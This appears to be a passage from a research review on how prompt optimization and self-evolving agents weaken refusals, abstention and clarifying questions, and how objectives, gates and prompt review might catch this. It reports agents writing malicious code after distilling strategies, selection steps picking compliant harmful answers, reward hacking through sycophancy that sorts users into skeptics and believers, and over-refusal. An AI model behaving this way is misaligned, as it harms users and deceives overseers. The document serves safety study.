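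A developer can't tell from a metric's name whether it rewards refusals. "Helpfulness" and "correctness" were two outputs of the same reward model, yet they moved attack success in opposite directions. Before the search, a developer can quickly check a metric by using it to score a few correct refusals and a few harmful answers to the same requests.

These searches used only harmful requests, which is unusual for a real product. But a public chatbot's logs will contain some harmful requests, and a company that optimizes on its logs may not read them all. The run with 10% harmful requests had a more realistic mix, but it also included fake feedback. No run combined a genuine correctness score with mostly harmless requests, so we don't know how small a share of harmful ones is enough to weaken refusals.

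### Advice distilled from harmless coding tasks

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied self-improving agents and found a large loss of refusals where all the training tasks were harmless. One of these agents, a coding agent called SE-Agent, summarizes its past attempts into strategies and puts them in the model's context for later tasks. As in prompt optimization, the weights stay the same and the text around the task changes. But SE-Agent accumulates this text from experience, whereas a prompt optimizer compares candidate prompts on a validation set and returns the best.

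The agent used Qwen3-Coder-480B and worked through 50 software-repair tasks in three rounds. The researchers then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code, first with a one-sentence prompt and then with the strategies and memories added. They ran similar before-and-after tests on Qwen2.5-72B, once with a memory of past programming runs and once with an automated workflow search.

| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals with a repair | Attack success before | Attack success after | Attack success with a repair |
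|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies from software repair | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory of programming runs | 46.3% | 11.9% | – | 53.1% | 75.0% | – |
| Workflow search | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

With the strategies, the coding agent refused 87 of the 160 requests instead of 159. It produced working malicious code for 33. In the other 40 cases it neither refused nor fully succeeded, for example because the code was incomplete or irrelevant. Refusals therefore fell by much more than harmful output rose, but a more capable model might succeed in those 40 cases.

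Meanwhile, the agent solved 30 of the 50 repair tasks with the strategies and 23 without them. A developer who looked only at that score would keep the strategies.

The fix was a short instruction telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, along with a reminder about safety when writing code. It recovered 12.5 of the 45 lost points, and the agent still solved 30 of the 50 repair tasks. The instruction restored some of the refusals without visibly lowering the task score, so better coding did not require losing all of them.

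The comparison doesn't show what caused the drop. The "before" prompt was only "You are a helpful Coding Assistant." The "after" prompt added the strategies, the memories and an introduction to them, which mentions three times that they can help the model complete the current task. Shao and colleagues don't report testing the introduction alone or unrelated text of the same length, so the cause could be the advice itself, the repeated mentions of completing the task, or the longer context.

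### Is the added length to blame?

Context length alone can change how often a model refuses. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded agents' contexts with random text and gave them harmful tasks. With 200,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell by at least half from about 80%. The direction of the change depends on the model, so no general correction for length exists.

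The shifts that Hadeliya and colleagues saw mostly began after 5,000 to 10,000 tokens of padding, and ordinary optimized prompts are far shorter than that. Pandey and colleagues found that GEPA's final prompts were often about twice as long as the initial ones. Length is therefore a weak explanation for changes caused by a typical optimized prompt, but a better one for changes in an agent that carries a large store of memories.

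*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on similar agents that included the length control missing from the coding experiment. The agents completed harmless tasks on websites and distilled what they learned into short entries. On new tasks, they retrieved the three most relevant entries at each step. The researchers then tested the agents on harmful browser tasks. As a control, they removed the entries and added extra description to the system instructions until the total length was the same as with the entries.

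| Model | Attack success with no entries | With entries from harmless tasks | With filler of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The filler changed attack success by at most 3 points, while the entries raised it by 5 to 16 points. Tests with household robots in a simulator showed the same pattern, though the filler made two of the five models slightly safer. This is good evidence that the content of the text matters, and that text from harmless work can make an agent more likely to do harm. It also makes the same explanation more plausible for the coding agent, although the two studies used different agents and kinds of requests.

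The researchers also read the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe. Most involved entries that described how to carry out a task, such as a standard sequence of steps, but not when to stop. In some others, the entry had shown the agent the right output format, which let it complete a task it had previously failed for technical reasons. These accounted for up to 17% of the cases in the browser tests and 18% to 39% in the household tests.

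In those cases, the agent may never have refused. Attack success rises when an agent becomes either more willing to do harm or more competent. Filler text can't separate the two because it teaches the agent nothing. Prompt optimization raises the same problem because it is meant to make the model more competent. A study of optimized prompts should therefore count explicit refusals as well as successful attacks.

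When agents also stored their own refusals of harmful tasks, attack success rose much less, but the agents' success on harmless tasks fell. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to over-refusal.

### How a workflow search removed refusals

The workflow search in Shao and colleagues' study is closer to prompt optimization because it selects versions by score. The program, AFlow, searches over *workflows*, which are code that determines which calls to make to a model and how to combine the results. It started with a single call that writes an answer and ran for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of harmless programming problems. The winning workflow generates three answers and asks the model to choose the best. Accuracy on the validation problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%.

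Nothing in this workflow mentions refusals, yet they fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step probably explains much of the drop. In one case that the researchers describe, it chose the most complete of three malicious programs because that program followed the request most closely. If the step also prefers any code to a refusal, the system refuses only when all three attempts are refusals. With independent attempts, that would happen with probability

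$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

or 4.8%, close to the 5.6% that the researchers measured. The attempts weren't really independent, because a model tends to respond to the same request in similar ways, particularly at the low randomness setting used here. The calculation shows only that choosing among answers can remove most refusals without any instruction against them.

Telling the selection step to avoid unsafe answers raised refusals to 13.1%, but the step can't choose a refusal if all three attempts comply. GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad don't usually add a selection step, but developers often use them to tune prompts in pipelines that already have one. An optimized instruction such as "choose the most complete answer" could then also favor compliant answers over refusals.

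### Why harmless tasks may leave refusals alone

As with abstention, if the model never refuses during the search, the optimizer does not select for or against refusals. Refusals of clearly harmful requests also come from the model's safety training, which an optimized prompt about arithmetic or parcel returns may not interfere with at all.

Some evidence suggests that refusals are robust when the harm is clear. Shao and colleagues gave seven models invented records in which bad decisions had earned high customer ratings. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the record in all 10 customer-service cases but in none of the 10 finance cases. For example, it refunded a customer who had only asked about the exchange policy, but when a user asked when to steal from a grandmother's retirement account, it refused and pointed out that the successful investments on record were legal. Other models were less selective,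 and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted inappropriately in 9 of the 10 finance cases.

Newer models' refusals may also be harder to weaken. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first directly and then through five agents that other researchers had built for scientific work. They counted a request as successful if at least one of three responses was harmful. The table shows the percentage-point change in attack success for requests sent without any trick or disguise.

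| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

With GPT-5.2, DrugAgent raised attack success from 2% to 72%, while STELLA did not change it. With GPT-6 Luna, none of the five agents made plain requests more successful, but all five raised attack success by 6 to 28 points when an attacker kept rephrasing the request based on the model's responses.

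People wrote these agents by hand and included tools and repeated model calls as well as instructions. Lee and colleagues did not isolate which part caused the change in refusals. Their results show that material written for legitimate work can leave refusals unchanged in one model and almost eliminate them in another. A finding about optimized prompts on one model would therefore be weak evidence about another.

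### How "always complete the task" could spread

A search on harmless tasks can still favor prompts that discourage refusals if the model sometimes over-refuses. Suppose a support assistant declines to discuss killing aphids and scores 0. The proposer reads the run and writes "Always complete the task; do not decline requests." This instruction is meant to fix the aphid refusal, but it applies to every request, including harmful ones.

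How such an instruction affects responses to harmful requests depends on whether it changes the model's ability to tell them from harmless ones or its refusal threshold, which is how harmful a request must seem before the model refuses. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analyzing yes-or-no decisions, measures these separately. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that a system prompt's style and clarity affected the threshold more, and more consistently, than the ability to tell requests apart. An instruction that reduces over-refusal would then usually reduce correct refusals too.

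A simple example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose the apparent harm of harmless requests is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Borderline harmful requests have a mean of 3 and blatant ones a mean of 5, both with the same standard deviation. The language model refuses any request whose apparent harm is above its threshold.

| Refusal threshold | Harmless requests refused | Borderline harmful requests refused | Blatantly harmful requests refused |
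|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 99.98% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 69.1% | 99.4% |
| 3.5 | 0.02% | 30.9% | 93.3% |

An instruction that moves the refusal threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 can add up to six points to the task score, because the model stops refusing harmless requests, so an optimizer would readily keep it. The refusal rate on borderline harmful requests, which the search doesn't test, also falls by 24 points, while the rate on blatantly harmful ones hardly changes. Moving the threshold again, from 2.5 to 3.5, would add less than one completed task in 150, so an optimizer would have almost no reason to favor an instruction that did this. It could still keep one that came with other improvements.

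If this is right, the risk is greatest for models that over-refuse on the developer's tasks, and for requests whose harm isn't obvious. In the shop example, the optimized prompt told the assistant to complete the request in its first reply. The assistant would probably still refuse to give out a reviewer's home address, but it might be less careful when someone asks to redirect a parcel on their former partner's account.

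Output rules can also weaken refusals, because a refusal breaks a rule that allows only a label or a runnable script. The model's safety training then conflicts with an explicit format instruction, even though nobody wrote that instruction with refusals in mind.

A direct test would take fairly little work, because many optimized prompts for harmless tasks already exist. Researchers could run the initial and optimized versions on harmful requests from the same field, both plain and rephrased, and on harmless requests that merely look harmful. They would also need to test a filler prompt of the same length and a copy of the optimized prompt without its instructions about completing tasks. If removing those instructions restored refusals, their wording would be the cause, and a developer might find it by reading the prompt. The test set should be large, because with 300 requests and an initial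 attack success rate of 7%, chance alone could produce a difference of about four points. A null result then couldn't rule out a small drop in refusals.

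## Does adding refusals to the objective prevent the loss?

A *refusal-aware objective* gives credit when the task model defers correctly and deducts points when it defers needlessly or fails to defer. In principle this removes the incentive to guess or comply, but the result depends on how the objective combines refusals with accuracy, which errors the refusal score counts, and how many test items that score covers.

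Testing whether adding refusals to the objective prevents the loss requires comparing three prompts: the initial prompt, one optimized for task success alone, and one optimized for both task success and refusals. Han and Kim made the equivalent comparison for abstention, and their safeguards eliminated much or all of the accuracy gain. The main studies of refusals each lack one of the three prompts, so they show how well optimizing for both goals can work, but not how much loss it prevented.

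### Four ways to combine the scores

Let *a*(*p*) be the accuracy of prompt *p* and *r*(*p*) its refusal score, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a search produces two candidates, prompt A with an accuracy of 0.72 and a refusal score of 0.90, and prompt B with an accuracy of 0.76 and a refusal score of 0.60. An optimizer that uses only accuracy returns B.

The simplest refusal-aware objective is a *weighted sum*:

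$$J(p) = a(p) + \lambda\, r(p)$$

B scores 0.04 higher on accuracy and A scores 0.30 higher on refusals, so the optimizer selects A only if λ, the weight on refusals, is above 0.04/0.30, or about 0.13. With a weight of 0.1, it still selects B even though the objective includes refusals.

A developer can set this weight without noticing, through the choice of validation items. Suppose the metric gives 1 for the right response to each item, whether that is an answer or a refusal, and a share *h* of the items call for a refusal. The average score is then (1 − *h*)*a* + *hr*, so *h* is the weight on refusals. A wins only if *h* is above about 0.118, which means at least 18 of 150 validation items must call for a refusal. If the developer samples items from logs in which 2% of requests call for a refusal, B wins easily. For A to win without adding items, the metric would have to count a wrong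 response to a harmful request at least 6.5 times as heavily as a failed task.

A *hard constraint* sets a floor instead of a price:

$$\max_p\ a(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r(p) \ge r_{\min}$$

If the refusal rate has a floor of 85%, prompt A wins however accurate prompt B is. Dong and colleagues used this kind of constraint when they limited transfers to a person. A floor is easier to explain than a weight, but a good prompt can fall below it by chance. If A's true refusal rate is 90% and the developer measures it on 50 items, the measured rate will be below 85% about one time in eight.

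A *gate* rejects or zero-scores whatever breaks a stated requirement. During the search, it can multiply the score of each output by 0 or 1:

$$s(x) = \mu(x)\, g(x), \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the output meets every requirement} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

After the search, a gate can instead compare each finished candidate with the initial prompt *p*₀. If *Vⱼ*(*p*) is the number of times prompt *p* breaks requirement *j*, the developer takes the most accurate candidate for which

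$$V_j(p) \le V_j(p_0) \quad \text{for every } j$$

and keeps *p*₀ if none qualifies. A gate of this kind can only choose among the prompts that the search happened to find.

With a *Pareto front*, the developer doesn't have to choose a weight or a floor in advance. The front keeps every prompt that no other prompt matches or beats on both scores. A and B both stay, while a prompt with scores of 0.70 and 0.85 drops out because A is better on both. Zhao, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on such comparisons in *Pareto Prompt Optimization*. The developer still has to pick one prompt, and picking the most accurate one would again select B. GEPA's Pareto selection doesn't solve this because it compares prompts across items rather than across goals.

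An early study, *Survival of the Safest* (Sinha, Cui and colleagues, 2024), found a real trade-off much like the one between A and B. It optimized prompts for GPT-3.5 in rounds that alternated between accuracy and security, measuring security as the share of 150 harmful requests that the model did not help with. On a task about the spelling of words, the prompt that ranked first by accuracy alone scored 0.71 on accuracy and 0.44 on security. With equal weights, the top prompt scored 0.61 and 0.93. The more secure prompt beats the other if security gets more than about 0.20 times the weight of accuracy. The choice of weight hardly mattered on the other two tasks in the comparison.

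Sinha and colleagues also ran four optimizers that scored prompts only on accuracy. The resulting prompts had security scores between 0.30 and 0.63 on the spelling task and between 0.63 and 1.00 on sentiment classification. The comparison doesn't include scores for the initial prompts, so we can't tell whether these optimizers lowered security or failed to raise it. The tests also used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date.

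### Why the refusal score must count both errors

A prompt that makes the model refuse everything gets a perfect score on a set of harmful requests. The security score in *Survival of the Safest* had this weakness. Under the instructions to the proposer, a canned refusal or a reply that more information was needed counted as not helping. Only accuracy on the ordinary task penalized needless refusals, and that task was very narrow. One of the resulting prompts told the model to return only the sentiment of a text. A model that follows this instruction may answer a harmful request with "negative," which is harmless but doesn't show that the model can recognize harm.

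Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, used a balanced score instead:

$$r = 0.5 \times \text{share of unsafe requests refused} + 0.5 \times \text{share of safe requests helped}$$

If a prompt makes the model refuse a share *q* of all requests regardless of content, its score is 0.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5 for any *q*. This includes always refusing (*q* = 1) and never refusing (*q* = 0). Always giving partial responses also scores 0.5, because each earns half credit. Only a prompt that helps the model tell the two kinds of request apart can score higher.

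The choice of unsafe requests still matters. For the earlier example of a refusal threshold, which uses invented distributions of apparent harm, the last two columns give the balanced score when the unsafe half of the test consists of borderline requests and when it consists of blatant ones.

| Refusal threshold | Harmless requests refused | Borderline harmful requests refused | Balanced score, borderline | Balanced score, blatant |
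|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 99.4% | 84.3% | 84.6% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 69.1% | 84.3% | 99.4% |
| 3.5 | 0.02% | 30.9% | 65.4% | 96.6% |

A score that counts only refusals of harmful requests is highest at the lowest threshold, where the model also refuses almost a third of harmless requests. The balanced score is highest at 1.5 when the harmful requests are borderline, but at 2.5 when they are blatant, and at 2.5 the model fails to refuse 31% of the borderline ones. A developer who fills the unsafe half with obvious requests for bomb recipes can therefore end up with a prompt that is too permissive, even though the score counts both kinds of error.

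### What MoMHa measured

MoMHa searches over the whole harness, the code around the model, so it can change more than a prompt optimizer can. The proposer is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads the earlier versions, their scores and transcripts of their runs before writing a new one. The search maximizes

$$R = \text{accuracy} + \lambda_s\,\text{safety} - \lambda_t\,\text{tokens}$$

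with λₛ set to 1, far above the 0.13 needed in the example. Saving 1,000 tokens is worth one percentage point of accuracy.

Mukherjee and Tanjim took the requests for their safety tests from U-SafeBench, a benchmark in which the right response depends on who is asking. For example, an assistant should not buy tequila for a user who has said they have hepatitis, but should for an ordinary adult. The tests cover illegal activity, physical harm and mental harm. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the task model during the search, then ran the finished harnesses on 12 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each response refused, complied or did something in between.

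| System | Balanced safety score |
|---|---|
| MoMHa | 0.781 |
| MoMHa, with one overall score as feedback instead of transcripts | 0.754 |
| TextGrad | 0.747 |
| MoMHa, without its written safety instructions | 0.716 |
| GEPA | 0.669 |
| Step-by-step prompt, no optimization | 0.642 |
| MIPROv2 | 0.641 |
| OPRO | 0.573 |
| Meta-Harness, the accuracy-only baseline | 0.569 |
| Refusing always, never or at random | 0.500 |

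MoMHa's joint search scored about 21 points higher on the safety tests than Meta-Harness (0.569), an earlier system that searches for accuracy alone. According to an appendix, however, Meta-Harness did no searching on these tests and ran a handwritten harness instead. The gap therefore shows that the joint search improved on a handwritten starting point, but not what an accuracy-only search does to refusals.

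The prompt optimizers' scores don't show damage either. On the safety tests, the balanced refusal score also served as the accuracy score, so an optimizer that searched on these items for accuracy would have been rewarded for correct refusals. The prompt that the paper prints for TextGrad and the step-by-step baseline tells the model to read the user's profile and refuse if the user's role makes the request illegal or unethical. TextGrad and GEPA scored higher than the step-by-step prompt, MIPROv2 scored the same, and OPRO scored seven points lower. OPRO didn't necessarily start from that prompt, so its lower score may not be a decline.

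The score of 0.716 comes from a search that kept safety in the reward but left out MoMHa's *safety skill*, a file of written safety instructions for the proposer. The 6.5-point drop therefore shows how much the instructions helped, not the effect of counting refusals in the reward. Most of the drop came from the physical-harm test, where the score fell from 75.5% to 63.1%, while the mental-harm score hardly changed.

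A later check makes the instructions look less useful. When Mukherjee and Tanjim emptied both the safety file and a file of suggested strategies and repeated the search on the physical-harm test, the result was 20% better on their combined measure of accuracy, safety and token cost. They suggest that the files can steer the proposer toward a worse strategy. Because they ran so few searches, the instructions' apparent effect on any one test could also be largely due to chance.

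The winning harness the proposer found for illegal activity puts the user's profile before the request and tells the model to check whether the profile rules the request out. If it doesn't, the model should answer directly. The step-by-step baseline often told people to consult a professional, which earned credit on unsafe requests but lost it on safe ones. MoMHa did better on both kinds of request, so its gains didn't come only from refusing more or less often.

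MoMHa's biggest limitation is that each kind of task had its own search and harness. The harness that solved math problems never had to refuse a harmful request, and the safety score in the combined results comes from the safety harnesses alone. MoMHa therefore shows that a search on refusal items can improve refusals. It doesn't show that adding a refusal term to the objective protects refusals when the developer is optimizing the prompt for something else, as developers of support assistants usually are.

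### Gates that gave up the accuracy gain

Han and Kim also tested two gates on their question-answering prompts. Both tests used the original 200-token limit, which cut off many responses.

The selection gate tested up to three of the best candidates from each search on the validation questions plus 50 unanswerable ones. A candidate passed only if it showed no net increase in violations of any requirement. On HotpotQA, all 21 optimized candidates failed, so the gate returned the initial prompt in all nine runs. Accuracy stayed at about 19%, and the whole gain from optimization was lost.

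The rejected prompts broke the requirements mainly because their responses were cut off. A developer who looked at the outputs could have raised the length limit instead of giving up the gain.

A rule that allows no net increase is also too strict for small test sets. In three of the nine runs, the initial prompt failed the comparison with its own earlier results by one or two items. If each of four independent requirements has a 20% chance of looking slightly worse when nothing has changed, an unchanged prompt passes only 41% of the time. On SQuAD 2.0, where no responses were cut off, the gate still returned the initial prompt in four of nine runs, and average accuracy was 50% to 61% instead of 72% to 78%. Allowing a small increase, based on how much results vary between repeated runs of the same prompt, would avoid many of these rejections.

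The in-loop gate gave an output a score of zero if it broke any requirement and told the proposer which one.

| HotpotQA accuracy, 200-token limit | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| In-loop gate | 47.4% | 18.6% | 37.7% |

GEPA lost 6 points of accuracy and TextGrad lost 14, but far more outputs were in the required format. The loss persisted when Han and Kim later tested the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The gated prompts led the model to write out its reasoning less often, which may be why they were less accurate, although nobody tested this separately.

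MIPROv2 returned the initial prompt in all six gated runs across the two datasets. With that prompt, the model broke the format rule on more than 90% of items, so the gated score was about 5% on HotpotQA and zero on SQuAD 2.0. Most violations were harmless because the model had only wrapped its answer in code-formatting marks, which a program can strip. Han and Kim couldn't determine why MIPROv2 adopted none of its candidates. A developer can check for widespread format failures before the search by scoring the initial prompt with the gate on. If nearly every answer fails, the requirement or the check needs fixing first.

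The in-loop gate also couldn't protect abstention directly, because every question in the search had an answer and so no output could break the rule about abstaining when information was missing. The gate enforced the format, citation and length rules, but abstention went untested until the end. Han and Kim intended both gates only as simple points of comparison, so the gates' failure is weak evidence about methods built to handle constraints.

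### When the proposer gets feedback on several goals

A good score may not produce a good prompt if the written feedback gets worse. *When Gradients Collide* (Darshan and Divekar, 2026) extended TextGrad to optimize prompts for LLM judges (models that grade text) on several criteria at once. Methods for training neural networks on several goals can adjust conflicting numerical gradients, but this doesn't work on TextGrad's written feedback.

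Darshan and Divekar identified two problems. When the critic commented on several criteria together, the focus of its feedback on the task fell from 9.0 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale. When they optimized instructions for each criterion and then pasted them into a single prompt, the Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, fell from 0.305 to 0.220. An earlier version of their abstract reported that optimization never improved on the initial prompt in 6 of 10 configurations, but the current version doesn't include that count.

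None of these prompts were for tasks that required refusals, so applying the results to refusals is an inference. The results suggest that a developer shouldn't ask one critic for general advice on both accuracy and refusals, or just append a separately optimized refusal paragraph to a task prompt. *Survival of the Safest* used a separate critic for each goal. MoMHa gave its proposer each item's score on every goal, along with transcripts, and this worked better than giving it a single overall score. Feedback can therefore cover several goals if the proposer can connect each failure to a goal and an item.

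### Over-correction on questions with false premises

Rewarding caution can also make a model too cautious. On Wang and colleagues' cancer questions, adding ordinary questions to the search removed most of the over-correction but also much of the improvement.

Results on their other datasets show that including both kinds of question isn't always enough. CREPE contains questions from a Reddit forum, and Syn-QA² contains artificial questions about facts from a database. The table shows results without retrieved documents. "Corrected" is the share of false-premise questions that earned the top grade, and "wrongly rejected" is the share of ordinary questions where the model treated a true premise as false or refused because of it.

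| Dataset and model | Result | Unoptimized | GEPA, false premises only | GEPA, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREPE, Gemini 3 Flash | Corrected | 70% | 81% | 81% |
| | Wrongly rejected | 0% | 5% | 3% |
| Syn-QA², Gemini 3 Flash | Corrected | 76% | 95% | 94% |
| | Wrongly rejected | 8% | 34% | 28% |
| Syn-QA², Gemma 4 E4B | Corrected | 38% | 53% | 82% |
| | Wrongly rejected | 21% | 38% | 72% |

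On CREPE, the mixed search kept all of the improvement and did slightly less harm than the one-sided search. On Syn-QA², the mixed search still more than tripled Gemini's wrongful rejections. For Gemma, it did more harm than the one-sided search.

The Gemma result may reflect how the questions were weighted rather than a failure of the optimizer. If false-premise and ordinary questions count equally, the mixed-search prompt averages 3.2 out of 5 on the published grades, against 3.0 for the unoptimized prompt, because its extra corrections of false premises outweigh its extra rejections of ordinary questions. But at the 13% rate of false premises that Wang and colleagues found in real questions, its average falls to about 2.3, while the unoptimized prompt stays at about 3.0. A developer can collect equal numbers of both kinds of question to measure each error rate well, but should then weight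 the rates by how often each kind occurs and how much harm each error does.

Weighting can't fix a lack of knowledge, though. Wang and colleagues gave the models individual premises from Syn-QA² and asked whether each was true. Gemma recognized 98% of the false premises but accepted only 9% of the true ones, so it rejected almost everything. Gemini recognized 92% of the false premises and accepted 74% of the true ones. If a model can't distinguish true premises from false ones, a prompt can make it accept more or reject more, but any improvement on one kind of question makes it less accurate on the other. Giving the model documents or a search tool may help more than further prompt optimization.

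### What a working objective needs

The search set has to include items where deferring is right. Without them, the refusal term has no effect, as with abstention under Han and Kim's in-loop gate. For the shop assistant, these items could include the request for another customer's address and the $900 refund.

Each item also needs a close match where deferring is wrong, such as a customer asking for their own saved address, or a refund request that the assistant may approve. Close matches are better than unrelated harmless requests, which would let the model pass by reacting to a topic or a word. A developer could make the test stricter by giving a point only when the model handles both items in a pair correctly. Prompts that always or never defer would then score 0 instead of 0.5.

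The number of items determines which changes the developer can detect. For two rates *r*₁ and *r*₂ measured on separate samples, the number of items per prompt is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\big[r_1(1-r_1) + r_2(1-r_2)\big]}{(r_1-r_2)^2}$$

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing both prompts on the same items usually reduces this number.

| Difference to detect | Items needed per prompt |
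|---|---|
| Refusals fall from 90% to 60% | about 30 |
| Refusals fall from 90% to 80% | about 200 |
| Refusals fall from 90% to 85% | about 680 |
| Accuracy rises from 72% to 76% | about 1,900 |

Han and Kim added 50 unanswerable questions to their selection gate. With that many items of one kind, a drop from 90% would have to be about 22 points or more to be detected reliably. The last row matters for the choice between A and B. Thirty refusal items are enough to show that B refuses less reliably, but a developer with a few hundred tasks can't be confident that B is more accurate. Because the evidence for the loss is so much stronger than the evidence for the gain, keeping A is the safer choice.

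Finally, the objective needs a reliable way to recognize deferral. A few lines of code can detect a fixed word such as "UNANSWERABLE", but a support assistant has to refuse and ask questions in ordinary language, which requires a judge to recognize. Judge errors shrink the measured difference between prompts. Suppose a judge catches 83% of refusals, the same rate at which Kirichenko and colleagues' judge caught abstentions, and mistakes 10% of other responses for refusals. The true gap of 0.30 between A and B is then measured as 0.22, and the weight needed to select A rises from 0.13 to 0.18.

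Checks on the judges in these studies were encouraging but small. Mukherjee and Tanjim had GPT-5.4 regrade 120 of MoMHa's responses, and its grades mostly matched the original judge's. Wang and colleagues compared their judge with three graduate students on 150 responses. For each student, the judge's grades were at least as close to the other two students' grades as that student's were. That check left out the cancer questions, which showed the largest over-correction, because grading them takes medical expertise.

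An optimizer also favors prompts whose responses the judge mistakenly scores highly, so the judge's agreement with human graders on ordinary responses isn't enough. If the judge counts "please consult a professional" as a refusal, the optimizer may settle on prompts that make the model add this line whenever a request is risky and then answer anyway. The developer should have people grade some responses produced under the highest-scoring prompts, where such mistakes are most likely to have accumulated.

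## Can reading and testing the optimized prompt catch the loss?

Reading an optimized prompt can catch an instruction never to ask questions, but it can miss wording that has the same effect indirectly. A behavioral test can catch both if it includes enough cases where the model should refuse, abstain or ask a clarifying question. The evidence on reading prompts comes from experiments on other kinds of unwanted behavior, and developers don't seem to have an established release test for these three behaviors.

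### What optimized prompts disclose

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, tested how much being able to read and edit an optimized prompt helps a developer. They ran GEPA with three deliberately exploitable scores and trained models on the same scores with reinforcement learning.

| Setting | Task | How a model can exploit the score |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Multiple-choice questions, half of them with a hint pointing to a wrong answer | Choose the hinted answer |
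| Targeted Sycophancy | Replies to users with false or speculative beliefs | Agree with users who have followed AI advice uncritically, and correct the skeptical ones |
| Word Chain | Link words through common phrases, then criticize the links | Leave out the flaws, because a grader reads the criticism and may reject the links |

The researchers checked whether the prompt optimized by GEPA described the exploit and whether the trained models mentioned it in their written reasoning. In all three settings, most of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the exploit, while trained models that exploited the score about as often mentioned it less consistently.

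One of the sycophancy prompts explicitly told the model to look through the user's history, classify the user as a "skeptic" or "believer", and then debunk the belief for skeptics or validate it for believers. The trained models' reasoning sometimes stated that a belief was false but very rarely mentioned sorting users by how trusting they were.

Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the parts of each prompt that described the exploit. The score GEPA had been raising generally fell, exploitation became rarer, and performance on the intended task improved. The prompts had also contained useful advice, and much of it remained after the deletion. In the invented shop example, the same repair would delete "Complete the request in your first reply" and keep the rest.

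The comparison with reinforcement learning somewhat favors prompts, because the researchers chose settings where a model can exploit the score without reasoning about it in writing. They also knew which exploit to look for, while someone reviewing a real prompt of several hundred words may not know how the score is flawed.

In a few cases, the language model deleted the main description of the exploit but left phrases that still caused some exploitation. In the hint setting, where some hints looked like a grading script, one such phrase was "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script." In the sycophancy setting, a leftover instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model endorse the user's beliefs.

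Optimized prompts may also not mention habits that the model already has. In an early version of Word Chain, the task model often wrote no self-criticism even before optimization, so GEPA did not need to add an instruction to hide flaws. Similarly, GPT-4.1-mini never abstained on Richter and colleagues' incomplete programming tasks, so it could keep guessing even if a prompt for those tasks did not mention guessing.

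None of the three settings tested refusals or clarifying questions. The closest match was a rule in the sycophancy score that replies to skeptical users should suggest talking to a human. The optimized prompts often told the model to direct those users to mental health professionals, so an optimized prompt can show that a score rewards sending people to a human. It might also show that a score penalizes this.

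### Wording that suppresses questions without mentioning them

Some instructions against deferring are easy to spot. Zhao and colleagues' tampered searches produced a section headed "Minimizing Refusals," which any reviewer should question. Instructions that read like ordinary good advice are harder to judge.

For example, "make reasonable assumptions" lets the model guess when information is missing, even though it doesn't forbid questions. If a customer with two pairs of trainers asks to return one pair without saying which, the assistant can assume they mean the newer pair. "Be thorough" can have a similar effect, because a completed return with a label and instructions looks more thorough than a one-line question. Both instructions are harmless or useful on most requests, so a reviewer would probably approve them.

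Worked examples can do the same without any instruction, as MIPROv2's demonstrations may have done in Richter and colleagues' study. Biddulph and Carroll also list examples as one way a prompt can cause exploitation without explaining it. Nobody seems to have tested the phrases one at a time on an optimized prompt, so these effects on questions are inferences.

It helps to read the prompt with a few specific requests in mind, such as the one about the trainers, and work out what the model would do if it followed each instruction literally. Comparing the optimized prompt with the initial one also helps, because the optimizer may have deleted a sentence about asking clarifying questions, which is easy to overlook when reading the new prompt alone. But if the model's tendency to abstain came from its training, as it did for GPT-4.1-mini on the math questions, the comparison won't show a deletion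 because the initial prompt never told the model to abstain.

Another instruction can override a sentence that is still in the prompt, as nearly all of the required wording was after Han and Kim's searches. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an agent that kept trying to read a file when it had no file tools, so four test cases timed out. The prompt's section on resources opened with an emphatic instruction to read the file. Adding an exception below that instruction fixed two of the cases. Moving the exception above it and stating that the exception took priority fixed all four. Both the position and the wording changed, so either could explain the improvement. An earlier, more emphatic instruction to finish every task could override a rule such as "ask if the request is unclear" in the same way.

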